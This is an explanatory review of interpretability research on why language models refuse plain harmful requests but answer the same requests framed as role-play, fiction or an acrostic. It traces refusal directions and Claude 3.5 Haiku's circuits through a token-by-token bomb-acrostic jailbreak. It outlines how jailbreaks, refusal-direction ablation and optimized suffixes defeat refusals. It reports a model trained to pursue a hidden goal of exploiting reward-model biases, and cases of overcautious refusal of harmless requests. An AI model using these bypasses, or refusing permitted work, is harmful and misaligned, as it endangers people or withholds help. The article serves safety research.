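# Whether language models internally register harm when a request is framed as fiction, role-play or a hypothetical

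## What would it mean for a model to register harm behind a fictional framing?

Developers train chat models, the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to answer ordinary requests and refuse dangerous ones. But a model that refuses a plain request for help with a crime may answer it if the user attributes the request to a character in a story or presents it as an exercise for experts. Researchers use the term "jailbreak" for any prompt that gets a model to give an answer it would normally withhold, and role-play is one of the best-known kinds.

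Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, measured how role-play affects refusals in four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and inspect. They took requests from two standard collections of harmful prompts and placed each one in four role-play templates. Depending on the model and the collection, the models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the plain requests, but only between 0% and 10.4% of the role-play versions, averaged over the four templates. For every model except Gemma, the plain prompts included a short standing instruction that the role-play prompts lacked, which may explain part of the drop. Some responses that weren't refusals may also have been harmless. Still, the drop is very large, even though the role-play prompts contained the harmful requests word for word.

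When a model complies with a harmful request framed as fiction, either nothing inside the model marks the request as dangerous, or something does and the model still doesn't refuse. Here, a model "registers" harm if its internal state on harmful requests differs consistently from its state on comparable harmless ones. This does not imply awareness or moral judgement. The requests must be comparable because a request about explosives and a request about cake differ in much besides harm. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore wrote a harmless partner for each harmful request by hand, with the same topic, grammatical form and output format.

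### Tokens, layers and the two measuring points

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers, and it updates that vector through a stack of layers. Every layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other tokens, and the multilayer perceptron then transforms each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector instead of replacing it:

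$$x \leftarrow x + \text{Attention}(x \text{ and earlier tokens}), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \text{MLP}(x)$$

The running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token, adds one token to the text, and repeats the process.

These models use one-directional attention, so a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. Text before a request can therefore change the model's state on the words of the request, but text after it can affect only later states. Role-play prompts usually have text in both places, with a character or assignment before the request and instructions about the answer after it.

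Before the model processes a user's message, software inserts it into a chat template, a fixed set of marker tokens that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. This creates two natural places to measure the model's internal state. The request position is the tokens of the request, or only the last of them. The response-start position is the template tokens that follow the request, which are the last tokens the model processes before it answers.

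These markers carry no content, but they affect refusal. When Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) left out the template tokens after the request in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on a set of harmful instructions fell from 96.0% to 58.9%, Llama 2 7B's from 100% to 85.3%, and Qwen2 7B's from 98.0% to 81.3%. Studies differ in which tokens they read. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the last token of the prompt for one model and the fifth from the end for another, so values from different studies are not directly interchangeable.

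### How researchers read and edit an internal state

Much of this research assumes that models represent concepts as directions in the space of possible vectors. Researchers usually find the direction for harm by taking the model's average state on harmful requests and subtracting its average state on harmless ones, a method called difference of means.

Suppose a model kept only two numbers per token. Two harmful requests produce the states (4, 6) and (6, 6), and two harmless ones produce (1, 3) and (3, 1). The harmful states average (5, 6) and the harmless ones (2, 2). The difference between these averages is (3, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by that length gives the unit direction (0.6, 0.8). A state's score along this direction is 0.6 times its first number plus 0.8 times its second. The harmful average scores 7.8 and the harmless average 2.8.

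A framed request might produce the state (7, 1), which scores 4.2 + 0.8 = 5.0, just under the midpoint of 5.3. That puts the request on the harmless side along this direction, although its state is about equally far from both averages and resembles neither. Very different states can have the same score because a score reduces a whole state to one number.

A linear probe is a scoring rule of the same sort, with a weight for each number in the state and a cut-off. Researchers normally fit the weights to labelled examples. If a probe separates harmful from harmless requests, the information is present at that point, but later layers may not use it.

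To test for use, researchers edit the state and watch the behaviour. Steering adds a direction: (7, 1) plus (3, 4) gives (10, 5), and the score rises from 5 to 10. Ablation removes whatever part of the state lies along the direction:

$$x' = x - (\hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r$$

Here $\hat r$ is the unit direction, and the example becomes (7, 1) − 5.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4, −3), which scores zero. This is below the harmless average of 2.8, so ablation does not turn a harmful state into a typical harmless one. If the model's answers change after the edit, the direction has some causal influence on them, either directly or through other things the edit disturbed.

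Unlike a difference of means, a sparse autoencoder does not require the researcher to choose the concept beforehand. It is an auxiliary network that learns to rebuild each state as a sum of a few items, called features, from a large dictionary. Each feature has its own direction, and researchers label it by examining which texts make it active. An attribution graph, the main instrument in the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, is a diagram of how features influenced one another on a single prompt.

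### The refusal direction and its revision

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used the difference of means to study refusal in 13 open-weight chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they compared average states over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at each template token after the request and in every layer. This gave them a set of candidate directions, from which they kept the one that controlled refusal best with the least effect on other behaviour. Ablating that direction made the models answer many harmful instructions that they had refused. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, a Gemma model refused to list the benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga could be dangerous.

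In the yoga case, the edited model refused a harmless request and gave a reason. An edit that produces a refusal is therefore weak evidence that the model registered any harm. Zhao and colleagues later separated a harmfulness direction, read at the end of the request, from the refusal direction, read just before the answer.

Arditi and colleagues described their result as an existence proof and their extraction method as probably not the best one. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) replaced the averaging with an optimisation that searched for directions meeting two conditions. Adding more of the direction had to make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it had to end refusals without changing answers to harmless requests. In the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones of such directions, with up to five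 dimensions, rather than a single direction. A cone here is defined by a set of basis directions, and any non-negative mixture of them also controls refusal.

They also checked whether these directions were separate mechanisms. Directions at right angles were not independent, since removing one weakened the other in later layers. Several directions passed a stricter test, which required that removing either one leave the strength of the other unchanged throughout the network.

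*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial explanation of why a single direction had worked so well. The paper computes separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. The similarity between two of them was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Yet adding any of the 11 raised refusals in much the same way, on both harmful and harmless prompts, and the refusals differed mainly in style. One direction can be enough to make a model refuse even where several contribute.

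Researchers still routinely use the single direction as a measuring tool, and sometimes as a starting point for something wider. *EmoRSS* (2026), for instance, finds the sparse-autoencoder features closest to it and treats them together as a refusal subspace. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) places identical content in twelve task frames, such as continuing a text or drafting a message, and reports that refusal changes with the frame and that different tasks have separate refusal directions. Those frames are not role-plays, but if something similar holds for role-play, a weak score along a direction computed from plain requests could mean either that the refusal signal shrank or that it moved to a direction nobody measured.

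### What counts as a framing

A framing is text around a request that presents it as something other than a plain request but leaves the request itself readable. A persona framing assigns the model a character, and a story framing places the request in a scene or plot. In a hypothetical, the user asks what would be true under some assumption. A professional exercise presents the request as part of legitimate work, such as research or security testing. The four templates of Chowdhury and colleagues are mostly professional exercises, set in academic threat analysis, military intelligence, a security exercise and historical case analysis, although each also gives the model a role.

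Real prompts rarely use just one tactic. *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024) extracts the tactics from 16,854 adversarial prompts in logs of real chatbot conversations and finds about six per prompt. A result attributed to role-play may therefore be partly due to instructions about tone or format in the same prompt.

Obfuscation differs from fictional framing because the user disguises the words of the request, by a cipher, an encoding or an acrostic, and the model has to reconstruct them. If no harm signal appears, the model may not have decoded the request yet, or may never decode it. Machine-optimised suffixes differ from both. They are strings that an algorithm tunes until the model complies, and they often look like gibberish. In *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, the optimised prompts had a perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model) of about 4,063 on one target model,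 against 8.65 for the paper's own natural-language attacks.

Arditi and colleagues studied one such suffix in a small Qwen model. It strongly reduced the model's activation along the refusal direction, and the attention heads that contributed most to that direction shifted their attention from the instruction to the suffix. They caution that they examined only one model and one suffix. The finding doesn't justify conclusions about role-play, where the surrounding text is ordinary prose with its own meaning.

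A framing leaves the harmful words visible from the start, so failure to decode them can't explain a weaker harm signal. But context can change what a request amounts to. A novelist who wants a villain to sound threatening, for example, does not need working instructions. A weaker harm signal inside a story could therefore be an error, or it could be a correct response to a request that has become less harmful. This is another reason to include the harmless partner request inside the same framing.

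### Three hypotheses

In a refusal reversal, a model refuses a request stated plainly but answers it when it is framed as fiction, role-play or a hypothetical. There are three broad accounts of what happens inside the model.

| Hypothesis | At the request position | At the response-start position | During the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model does not register the harm | Harm signal weak | Refusal signal weak | Harm signal stays weak, even as dangerous content appears |
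| The model registers the harm but does not refuse | Harm signal strong | Refusal signal weak | Harm signal may stay strong while the answer continues |
| The model registers the harm late | Harm signal weak | Refusal signal weak | Harm signal rises once the answer contains dangerous words, and a refusal may follow |

The middle column, the response-start position, does not separate the hypotheses, yet much of the earlier work measured there. Those studies found that jailbreak prompts resemble harmless ones at that position, but Zhao and colleagues point out that this may only be because the model accepted both. Measuring at the request as well isolates the case where the model registers harm but does not refuse. To tell whether the model registers harm late or never, researchers have to follow its state through the answer, token by token.

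Interventions can provide limited evidence that a model registers harm. If the harm signal is intact but no longer triggers refusal, repairing the model's state at the start of the response should restore the refusal. But forcing a refusal signal into a model that registered no harm would also make it refuse, as the yoga example shows. A restored refusal is therefore informative only when combined with a measurement of the harm signal at the request.

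Real cases are also likely to be less clear-cut than these hypotheses. A framing might only halve the harm signal, or it might work in different ways on different requests.

*HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark of harmful behaviour in the reasoning that some models write out before answering, separates two patterns that correspond loosely to the first two rows of the table. In one, the model argues that the request does not count as harmful because it is fictional, hypothetical or academic. In the other, the model acknowledges the harm and then overrides that concern. However, written reasoning is an output of the model and may not match the internal states that produced it.

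### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed a precursor to these hypotheses that concerns training instead of internal states. They described two ways in which safety training fails. Competing objectives arise because developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. Mismatched generalisation arises because a model learns its abilities from far more varied text than its safety training covers, so it can follow requests in forms it never learned to refuse.

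They placed role-play personas mainly under competing objectives and obfuscation under mismatched generalisation. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) likewise assigns "for research" and "for educational purposes" framings to competing objectives. On that reading, framed requests should fit the second hypothesis, in which the harm signal is present but the pull towards following instructions outweighs it, and obfuscated requests should fit the first.

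The two failure modes that Wei and colleagues describe, mismatched generalisation and competing objectives, correspond only loosely to whether a model registers harm. If safety training never covered fiction, a model could still register the harm in a story without having learned to refuse in response, which would be mismatched generalisation with an intact harm signal. Competing objectives also matter when a model registers harm late. Wei and colleagues argue that once a response is under way, training on ordinary text strongly favours continuing it over abruptly reversing, so a model that registers the harm mid-answer may continue anyway.

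Their experiments support the distinction only with evidence from the models' outputs. On 32 harmful prompts, the most effective role-play they tried drew on-topic answers from GPT-4 in 75% of cases and from Claude v1.3 in none. An encoding attack succeeded in 34% of cases on GPT-4 and 38% on Claude v1.3. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, complied with the same role-play 97% of the time but mostly failed to interpret the encoded requests. These results show that the two kinds of attack depend on different things.

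Claude v1.3 had a perfect score, but it also refused a harmless control request placed in the same role-plays. It had apparently learned to refuse the role-plays themselves, whatever the request. Refusal rates alone cannot distinguish this from recognition of the harm. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the two failure modes as a prominent hypothesis about causes that remain poorly understood. Wei and colleagues had no access to the internals of GPT-4 or Claude, and they left open whether interpretability research could explain what safety training had done inside such models.

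## How does Claude 3.5 Haiku get from dangerous content to a refusal?

Anthropic has the access to its models' internals that Wei and colleagues lacked. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, March 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight production model Anthropic released in October 2024, arrives at a refusal. It describes a chain that runs from features for dangerous subject matter, through features for harmful requests, to the first word of the refusal. The early features respond to what a text is about and the later ones to a user asking an assistant for something harmful, so a fictional framing could affect the two differently.

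### Building an attribution graph

Single neurons are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* (2025), therefore train an auxiliary network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's multilayer perceptrons with more interpretable units. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder takes a perceptron's input and predicts its output. At layer $\ell$ it reads the residual stream $x^\ell$ and computes how active each of its features is:

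$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right)$$

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero, so most features are silent on any given token. A feature that reads at one layer can write to the perceptron output of that layer and of every later one. The predicted output at layer $\ell$ therefore adds up contributions from all the layers so far:

$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

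Training reduces the gap between the transcoder's predicted outputs and the real ones, and a penalty keeps the number of active features small. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features across all layers.

Replacing the perceptrons with the transcoder gives a replacement model that only roughly copies the original. In an 18-layer test model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, a set that left out the easiest predictions. For each prompt they study, the researchers correct the replacement model by adding error nodes, which hold the difference between the real perceptron outputs and the transcoder's predictions. They also fix the attention patterns, the weights that determine how much each token takes from earlier ones, at their values in the original model. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original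 on that prompt, but may compute it differently. Error nodes have no interpretation and no incoming connections, so when one affects the output, the researchers can't trace that effect back any further.

With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activity of the source feature and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight connecting it to the target. Suppose one source has activity 2 and weight 1.5, and another has activity 4 and weight −0.5. They contribute 3 and −2, so the target receives 1 and becomes active only if its threshold is below 1. Features inhibit each other through negative contributions like the second one.

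An attribution graph maps these effects for a single output token. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt tokens, the error nodes and the candidate outputs. Even for a short prompt, a full graph can have millions of connections. A pruning algorithm keeps the nodes that most influence the output, which typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the share of behaviour explained by 20%. Hundreds of nodes usually remain, and researchers group those with related meanings and similar roles by hand. "Harmful request" in the graphs below is one such group, and its boundaries are partly a matter of judgement.

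The graphs hold attention fixed, so they show what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. A framing that worked mainly by redirecting attention might barely show up in them.

The graph describes the replacement model, so researchers test it by intervening in the original. They set a group of features to a new value, usually a negative multiple of its normal activity, and record how other features and the text change. Lindsey and colleagues finalized their labels and groupings before measuring these effects. They give most weight to changes in the model's output, because some effects on intermediate features follow automatically from how the intervention works. They estimate that they gained satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

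Outsiders cannot repeat this work on Claude 3.5 Haiku because Anthropic has not released its weights, but they can apply the same method to open-weight models with *circuit-tracer*, an open-source tool available on PyPI.

### The bleach-and-ammonia advertisement

Claude 3.5 Haiku will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach, or for cleaning with ammonia. It refuses to write one for cleaning with both, because the mixture gives off chloramine, a toxic gas. Neither product makes the request dangerous by itself, so the model has to use knowledge about the combination.

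Lindsey and colleagues traced the refusal back from its first word, "I". Fine-tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, has given Claude's refusals a standard opening, so that word is a reasonable stand-in for the initial decision to refuse, but it is only one token of the response. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), which applies attribution graphs to replies about suicidal ideation, instead traces up to ten of the most distinctive content words in each response and merges the results.

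In the graph for the advertisement, the words for cleaning, bleach and ammonia activate features for those things, which together activate a group for the dangers of mixing household chemicals. This group feeds a chain of features that lead to refusal: a human has made a harmful request, the assistant should refuse, and the refusal should begin with "I". Features for a conversation between a user and an assistant also feed the chain. The danger features also feed a separate group for an assistant warning a user, but the assistant and refusal features inhibit that group. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning pushed the model so strongly towards its standard refusal that it displaces a warning that would otherwise be appropriate.

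They then suppressed three of the groups in turn.

| Group suppressed | Effect inside the model | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers of mixing bleach and ammonia | Refusal and warning features both weaken | The advertisement, with a warning later in the text |
| Harmful request | The immediate refusal disappears, but the knowledge of the danger remains | Something closer to a public safety notice than an advertisement |
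| User and assistant context | The standard refusal weakens and no longer inhibits the warning | An immediate warning |

The warning in the first case came late because the researchers suppressed the danger features only in the prompt. Once the model had written the names of the two chemicals itself, those words could activate the features again.

Suppressing the group of harmful-request features stopped the model from refusing, but it still wrote a warning about the danger. The model's information that a mixture is dangerous is therefore at least partly separate from the features that mark a request as one to refuse. A study that counted only refusals would score the warning as compliance.

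The figures in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* show interventions at strengths of −2 and −3, which means that the researchers drove the features well below zero instead of just switching them off. The results are good evidence that the feature groups can control the response, but weaker evidence of how much each group contributes at its normal level.

### A direct request for a weapon

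The second graph covers a plain question about how to make a bomb. The word "bomb" activates features for bombs and other weapons. These combine with the word "make" to activate narrower features for making a bomb, which in turn activate features for requests about dangerous weapons. Together with features for dialogue and for requests in general, those features activate the harmful-request and refusal features that promote the opening "I".

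Recognizing the weapon is therefore only the first step toward a refusal. A question about the history of bombs would presumably also activate the bomb features, but would activate the features for making a bomb much less. In the acrostic jailbreak, where the user hides the word "bomb" and the model spells it out, the bomb features became active before the features for making a bomb did, and the refusal came late.

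Arditi and colleagues' work on the refusal direction suggests a similar order of events in open-weight models. As *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* summarises it, the early and middle layers compute whether to refuse, the middle layers write the result along the refusal direction, and the later layers use it to produce the refusal. The graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest what happens in the first stage.

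Claude 3.5 Haiku uses a different circuit to decline questions it cannot answer. When Lindsey and colleagues asked which sport an invented person plays, the model again began with "I apologize". The responsible features, labelled "can't answer", appear to be active by default in any exchange between a user and the assistant. Features for familiar names and known answers inhibit them, so the model answers the same question about Michael Jordan.

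Refusals of harmful requests seem to have the opposite default, since the model refuses only after dangerous content activates the harmful-request features. If this contrast holds beyond the few prompts studied, a framing could prevent a refusal by reducing the usual input to those features, without having to override a refusal already under way.

### From many harm concepts to harmful requests

Two graphs can't show how the model handles blackmail or hacking. To look beyond individual prompts, Lindsey and colleagues used global weights, which estimate how strongly one feature feeds another across text in general. The starting point is a raw weight $V_{ij}$, which measures how closely the output direction of feature $i$ matches the input direction of feature $j$. With millions of features, many raw weights link pairs that are never active together and so have no practical effect. Ameisen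 and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each weight by a measure of joint activity:

$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over a large body of text. The fraction is the average activity of the source, weighted most heavily where the target is strongly active.

Lindsey and colleagues started from a general harmful-request feature and followed these weights in both directions. They found features for particular kinds of harm upstream, such as assassination, criminals and blackmail, and refusal features downstream, in deeper layers. The features for particular harms are not specific to conversations with an assistant.

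To corroborate this account, the researchers built attribution graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark for testing refusals, and ranked features by their average influence. Several dozen features were consistently influential when the model refused, and they had strong global weights between them. They formed loose clusters by meaning, which suggested a mechanism more complicated than a single yes-or-no classifier. This is consistent with the cones of refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found in open-weight models.

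From this analysis, Lindsey and colleagues distinguish two categories of features. Those in the first respond to a particular dangerous concept, such as a backdoor in computer hacking, and are active mostly in the kind of text used for pretraining, when the model learns to predict web pages, books and other documents. They activate features in the second category, which respond to many kinds of harmful request and are typically active in transcripts where a human asks an assistant for something harmful. Lindsey and colleagues also report finding very few refusal features in feature dictionaries trained only on pretraining text. They propose that the model learns many separate concepts of harm in pretraining, and that fine-tuning then combines them into general harmful-request features that trigger a refusal.

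They present this as a hypothesis, and each piece of evidence for it has a weakness. A dictionary can only pick up features that its training text activates. Refusal features may therefore be scarce because web pages seldom contain refusals, not because the features arose in fine-tuning. The corrected global weights depend heavily on which features are active together, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge, and harmful requests mention harmful topics. The 200 graphs are better evidence on this point because they trace effects within individual prompts.

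The same paper reports a related result from a different model, which other Anthropic researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting known biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One feature represented those biases and, in ordinary documents, was active almost only where the text discussed them. Yet it was active in all 100 short conversations the researchers tried, and in only one of the 100 when they removed the conversational format. This shows that the format of a conversation can, by itself, activate a concept that the model otherwise uses in a narrow context. Harm concepts may not develop in the same way, because this model received unusual training on documents about the biases.

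### A prediction for fiction

The two categories of features may respond differently to fictional framings, though this is an inference from the circuit, because the refusal graphs described above cover only plain requests. Suppose a user asks for dangerous instructions as part of a scene in a novel. The prompt still contains the dangerous words, and the model learned its features for particular harms from text that includes stories, so those features should stay active. But the prompt looks less like a person asking an assistant for help with a crime, so the harmful-request features might receive less input and stay weak.

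That outcome would fall between the first two hypotheses in the previous section's table, because the model would represent the dangerous subject without classifying the request as harmful. Whether this counts as registering harm depends on the feature. A feature for explosives would also be active on a harmless question about demolition. A feature for the dangers of mixing chemicals comes closer to marking harm, because it responds to the hazard itself.

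There are good reasons to doubt the prediction. A role-play prompt still arrives in the user's turn of the chat template, so the features for a user talking to an assistant should remain active. Fine-tuning may also have included harmful requests inside stories, which could have trained the harmful-request features to respond to them. And a framing could leave those features fully active but weaken their effect on the refusal features downstream. The global weights could not show whether the prediction is right, because the correction for joint activity handles inhibition poorly, and a fictional context might act through inhibition. Testing the prediction would require directly comparing these features on plain and framed requests.

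### A harmful purpose added to a harmless question

Anthropic has tested the opposite kind of context, which makes a request seem more harmful. In a study published in *Circuits Updates* (2025), Goel, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 multiple-choice questions with two options each. The model answered them all correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when the researchers paired each question with a statement suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer. They call this effect harm pressure and ask readers to treat the findings as preliminary.

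Guessing between two options would give about 50% accuracy, and reliably choosing the wrong one would give close to zero. The model was therefore not reliably choosing the wrong option. The harmful statement seems to have disrupted how it selected an answer.

Goel and colleagues first checked whether the statement had changed what the model represented as true. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that are active on the correct option of a multiple-choice question. Their total activity fell under harm pressure but stayed higher on the correct option than on the incorrect one in 93% of cases, so the information needed for the right answer was mostly still there.

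An attention head compares a query, computed from the current token, with a key computed from each earlier token, and takes more information from the tokens that match best. Some heads normally use this matching to find the correct option and pass its letter on. Under harm pressure, these heads often attended to a wrong option instead. If the model had selected the right answer and reversed it only at the last moment, they would still have attended to the correct option.

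The researchers traced the interference largely to one feature, which they called "refuse and redirect". In ordinary conversations, it is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. When this feature shapes the query and harm-detection features shape the key, the attention score drops. The interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. The refuse-and-redirect feature had almost no interaction with the correct-answer features. It apparently steers attention away from text that the model marks as harmful, sometimes at the expense of the correct answer.

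Suppressing this one feature restored accuracy to 93%, and so did suppressing only its effect on the queries of some middle-layer attention heads. Suppressing the harm-detection feature on the correct option did not consistently restore the right answer, but strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. Goel and colleagues suggest this may be because many features across several layers contribute to the assessment of harm before it reaches the refuse-and-redirect feature. If so, measuring any one harm feature could miss much of the signal. The study also examines how features determine attention patterns, which ordinary attribution graphs hold fixed.

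The base model, which has not been fine-tuned as an assistant, scored 100% even with the harmful statements. This result is consistent with the idea that fine-tuning connects harm concepts to the model's response, and it is a more direct comparison than the scarcity of refusal features in a dictionary. Goel and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning created the mechanism or extended one that the base model already had.

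Here the surrounding text made the model treat a harmless question as part of something harmful, while its representation of the correct answer mostly survived. A fictional framing would have to make the model treat a harmful request as part of something harmless. Context may not remove harm as easily as it adds it, because the added statement contains harmful words of its own and a fictional framing leaves the request's dangerous words in place. To prevent a refusal, the framing would have to stop the features those words activate from reaching the harmful-request features, or weaken the later effects of the harmful-request features.

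## What happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it noticed the harm too late?

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku responded to a jailbreak that used an acrostic rather than fiction, role-play or a hypothetical. They gave the model a nonsense phrase whose initials spelled "bomb" and asked it to put the letters together and explain how to make one. The model wrote the word, restated the request, gave a sentence of partial information, and then refused to continue. When the researchers asked directly how to make a bomb, it refused immediately.

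Claude 3.5 Haiku both complies and refuses within one short answer here, so the researchers could follow the harm-related features from token to token. This makes the case a useful test of the idea that a model may register harm only after it starts answering.

### How the model wrote a word it had not represented

The model's first word was "BOMB". The attribution graph for that word does not support the idea that the model had decoded it and then either missed or ignored the danger, as the answer alone might suggest.

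For each word of the phrase, features for that word and features for taking initials together activated features that promote outputs containing a particular letter. These paths worked in parallel, each raising the scores of outputs that matched its letter. In the graph, the model never combined their results into a representation of the whole word before producing it.

Suppose one path adds 2 to the score of every word that starts with B, another does the same for words with O as the second letter, and a third does so for words with M as the third letter. "Limb" then scores 2, "book" scores 4, and "bomb" gets the highest score, 6, although no step uses the word's meaning.

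The model almost always got the first three letters right, but about 10% of the time it produced a non-word with the wrong ending. These errors fit the idea that it had not identified the word before spelling it, since it would presumably have made fewer of them if it had. One group of features for the letter B did not promote the correct output at all, which surprised the researchers and may explain the errors.

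In Claude 3.5 Haiku, harmful-request features are often active on the line breaks between the user's message and the assistant's turn, but they were barely active around there on the acrostic prompt. Two features that seem related to harmful requests or refusals reached only about 2% of their level on the plain request. Another feature, which often accompanies refusals but is less specific, reached 30%. A feature that responds most strongly to weapons, and more weakly to making other things, showed some activity on the user's instruction to explain how to make something.

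A researcher who measured the model's activations only on the prompt would therefore have found little sign of harm. That result would have been accurate, because the model had not yet put together the word that made the request dangerous.

### Topic and request stayed apart

After the model wrote "BOMB", the decoded word was part of the text from which it computed the next token. Features for bombs were active, but the model still did not refuse. Lindsey and colleagues searched this token for features that might relate to harmful requests or refusals and found two plausible candidates. One reached about 30% of its maximum on the plain request, and the other about 10%.

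The next few words of the answer restated the request. The attribution graphs for those words show copying, repetition of earlier patterns and simple grammar, with no strong path towards refusal. The graphs cannot show why that path was missing, because they include only features that were active on the prompt.

Lindsey and colleagues compared the two prompts and found a possible reason for the delay. In the plain question, "make" and "bomb" are in the same short phrase and together activate the features for making a bomb. In the acrostic prompt, the instruction was in the user's turn and the word "bomb" was in the assistant's. Only attention could combine them, and the researchers propose that it failed to. The features for making a bomb were inactive when "bomb" first appeared and became active a few tokens later, when the model's restatement put "make" and "bomb" in the same phrase.

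To test this, the researchers activated one of the bomb-making features when the word "bomb" first appeared, at ten times the level the feature later reached by itself. The harmful-request features then became active, and the model could refuse immediately. The researchers repeated the experiment with early-layer features that respond to the word "bomb" in more general contexts. Activating these features at a range of strengths never made refusal the most likely outcome. It raised the probability of refusal from a negligible level to at most 6%, although it sometimes led the model to refuse before the next sentence.

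The contrast between the two interventions is the strongest evidence in this case. Both added information about bombs, so the refusal probably depended on information that someone wanted to make a bomb, not on the subject alone.

Amplifying the feature to ten times its usual strength could trigger a refusal, but that does not prove that the feature's absence fully explains the delay. The refusal appeared only when the researchers let the attention patterns change in response to the edit. The feature therefore causes the refusal partly through attention, which the graphs leave out.

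### Refusing in the middle of a sentence

The harm-related features were weak at first but became stronger after the model had restated the request. Two features for making a bomb reached roughly 80% of their level on the plain request. The model still gave some of the information. The table shows the answer from its first word to the refusal.

| Point in the answer | Harm-related activity | Tendency to refuse |
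|---|---|---|
| Before the first word | Two relevant features at about 2% of their plain-request level, and a less specific one at 30% | The model writes the decoded word |
| After the word "BOMB" | Two candidate features at about 30% and 10% | Negligible |
| After the model restates the request | Two features for making a bomb at about 80% | About 5% chance that a refusal begins with the next word |
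| One word into the explanation | No separate figure | About 30% of completions avoid giving specifics |
| After the first specific detail | No separate figure | Very low until the clause or sentence ends |
| Start of the next sentence | Harmful-request features promote a change of course | The model refuses |

The 5% and 30% figures measure different things. The first is the chance that the next word begins a standard refusal. The second covers completions in which the model named only a general category and added a clause declining to be specific. Such completions may have been comparatively common because they finish the sentence while withholding the dangerous details.

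Lindsey and colleagues describe two competing tendencies in the model at this stage, one to refuse the request and one to finish the explanation it had started. They examined by hand the plausible alternatives for each word after the model's first specific detail. Nearly all of these alternatives continued the explanation until the next comma or full stop.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, attributes the delay partly to "a tension between grammatical coherence and safety mechanisms". It also says the model recognised the request as dangerous well before it could turn the conversation around. In the measurements, that interval runs from the restated request to the start of the next sentence. The model had hardly registered the harm before this interval. It then continued its answer even though the features for making a bomb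 were strongly active.

The acrostic therefore fits two of the hypotheses about framing at different times. The model registered the harm late, and then continued to the end of the sentence without refusing. A measurement averaged over the whole answer would obscure this change.

The outcome also depended on small details of the prompt. When the researchers replaced one word of the acrostic with another that had the same initial, leaving the decoded word and the question unchanged, the model refused with high probability immediately after restating the request. The probabilities in the table therefore apply to one prompt and do not estimate how often late refusals happen in general.

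### Why the refusal came with a new sentence

The refusal began with "However". In the graph for that word, bomb-making features, active on the model's own restatement, helped activate the harmful-request features. These combined with new-sentence features, which are active on punctuation such as full stops. A sentence boundary seems to make a contrasting word more likely, so it is a natural place for a refusal to begin.

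Full stops may also matter because models tend to store information at them. Lindsey and colleagues found several cases where Claude 3.5 Haiku stored important information at punctuation and line breaks. When it wrote rhyming couplets, for example, features for possible second-line rhymes were active at the line break before that line. The researchers ask whether punctuation and similar markers generally help a model correct itself after a jailbreak, but one case is not enough to tell.

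In the graph for "However", one group of refusal features suppressed the word, which seems contradictory. These features instead promoted "I", the usual opening of a direct refusal. The model was apparently computing two ways to refuse, one that acknowledged the text so far and one that broke off without acknowledging it.

The researchers then set the new-sentence features to zero in two versions of the same experiment. In one, they held the attention patterns at their original values, and the model mostly stopped writing "However" and refused directly. In the other, they let the attention patterns change in response, and the model kept answering the harmful request.

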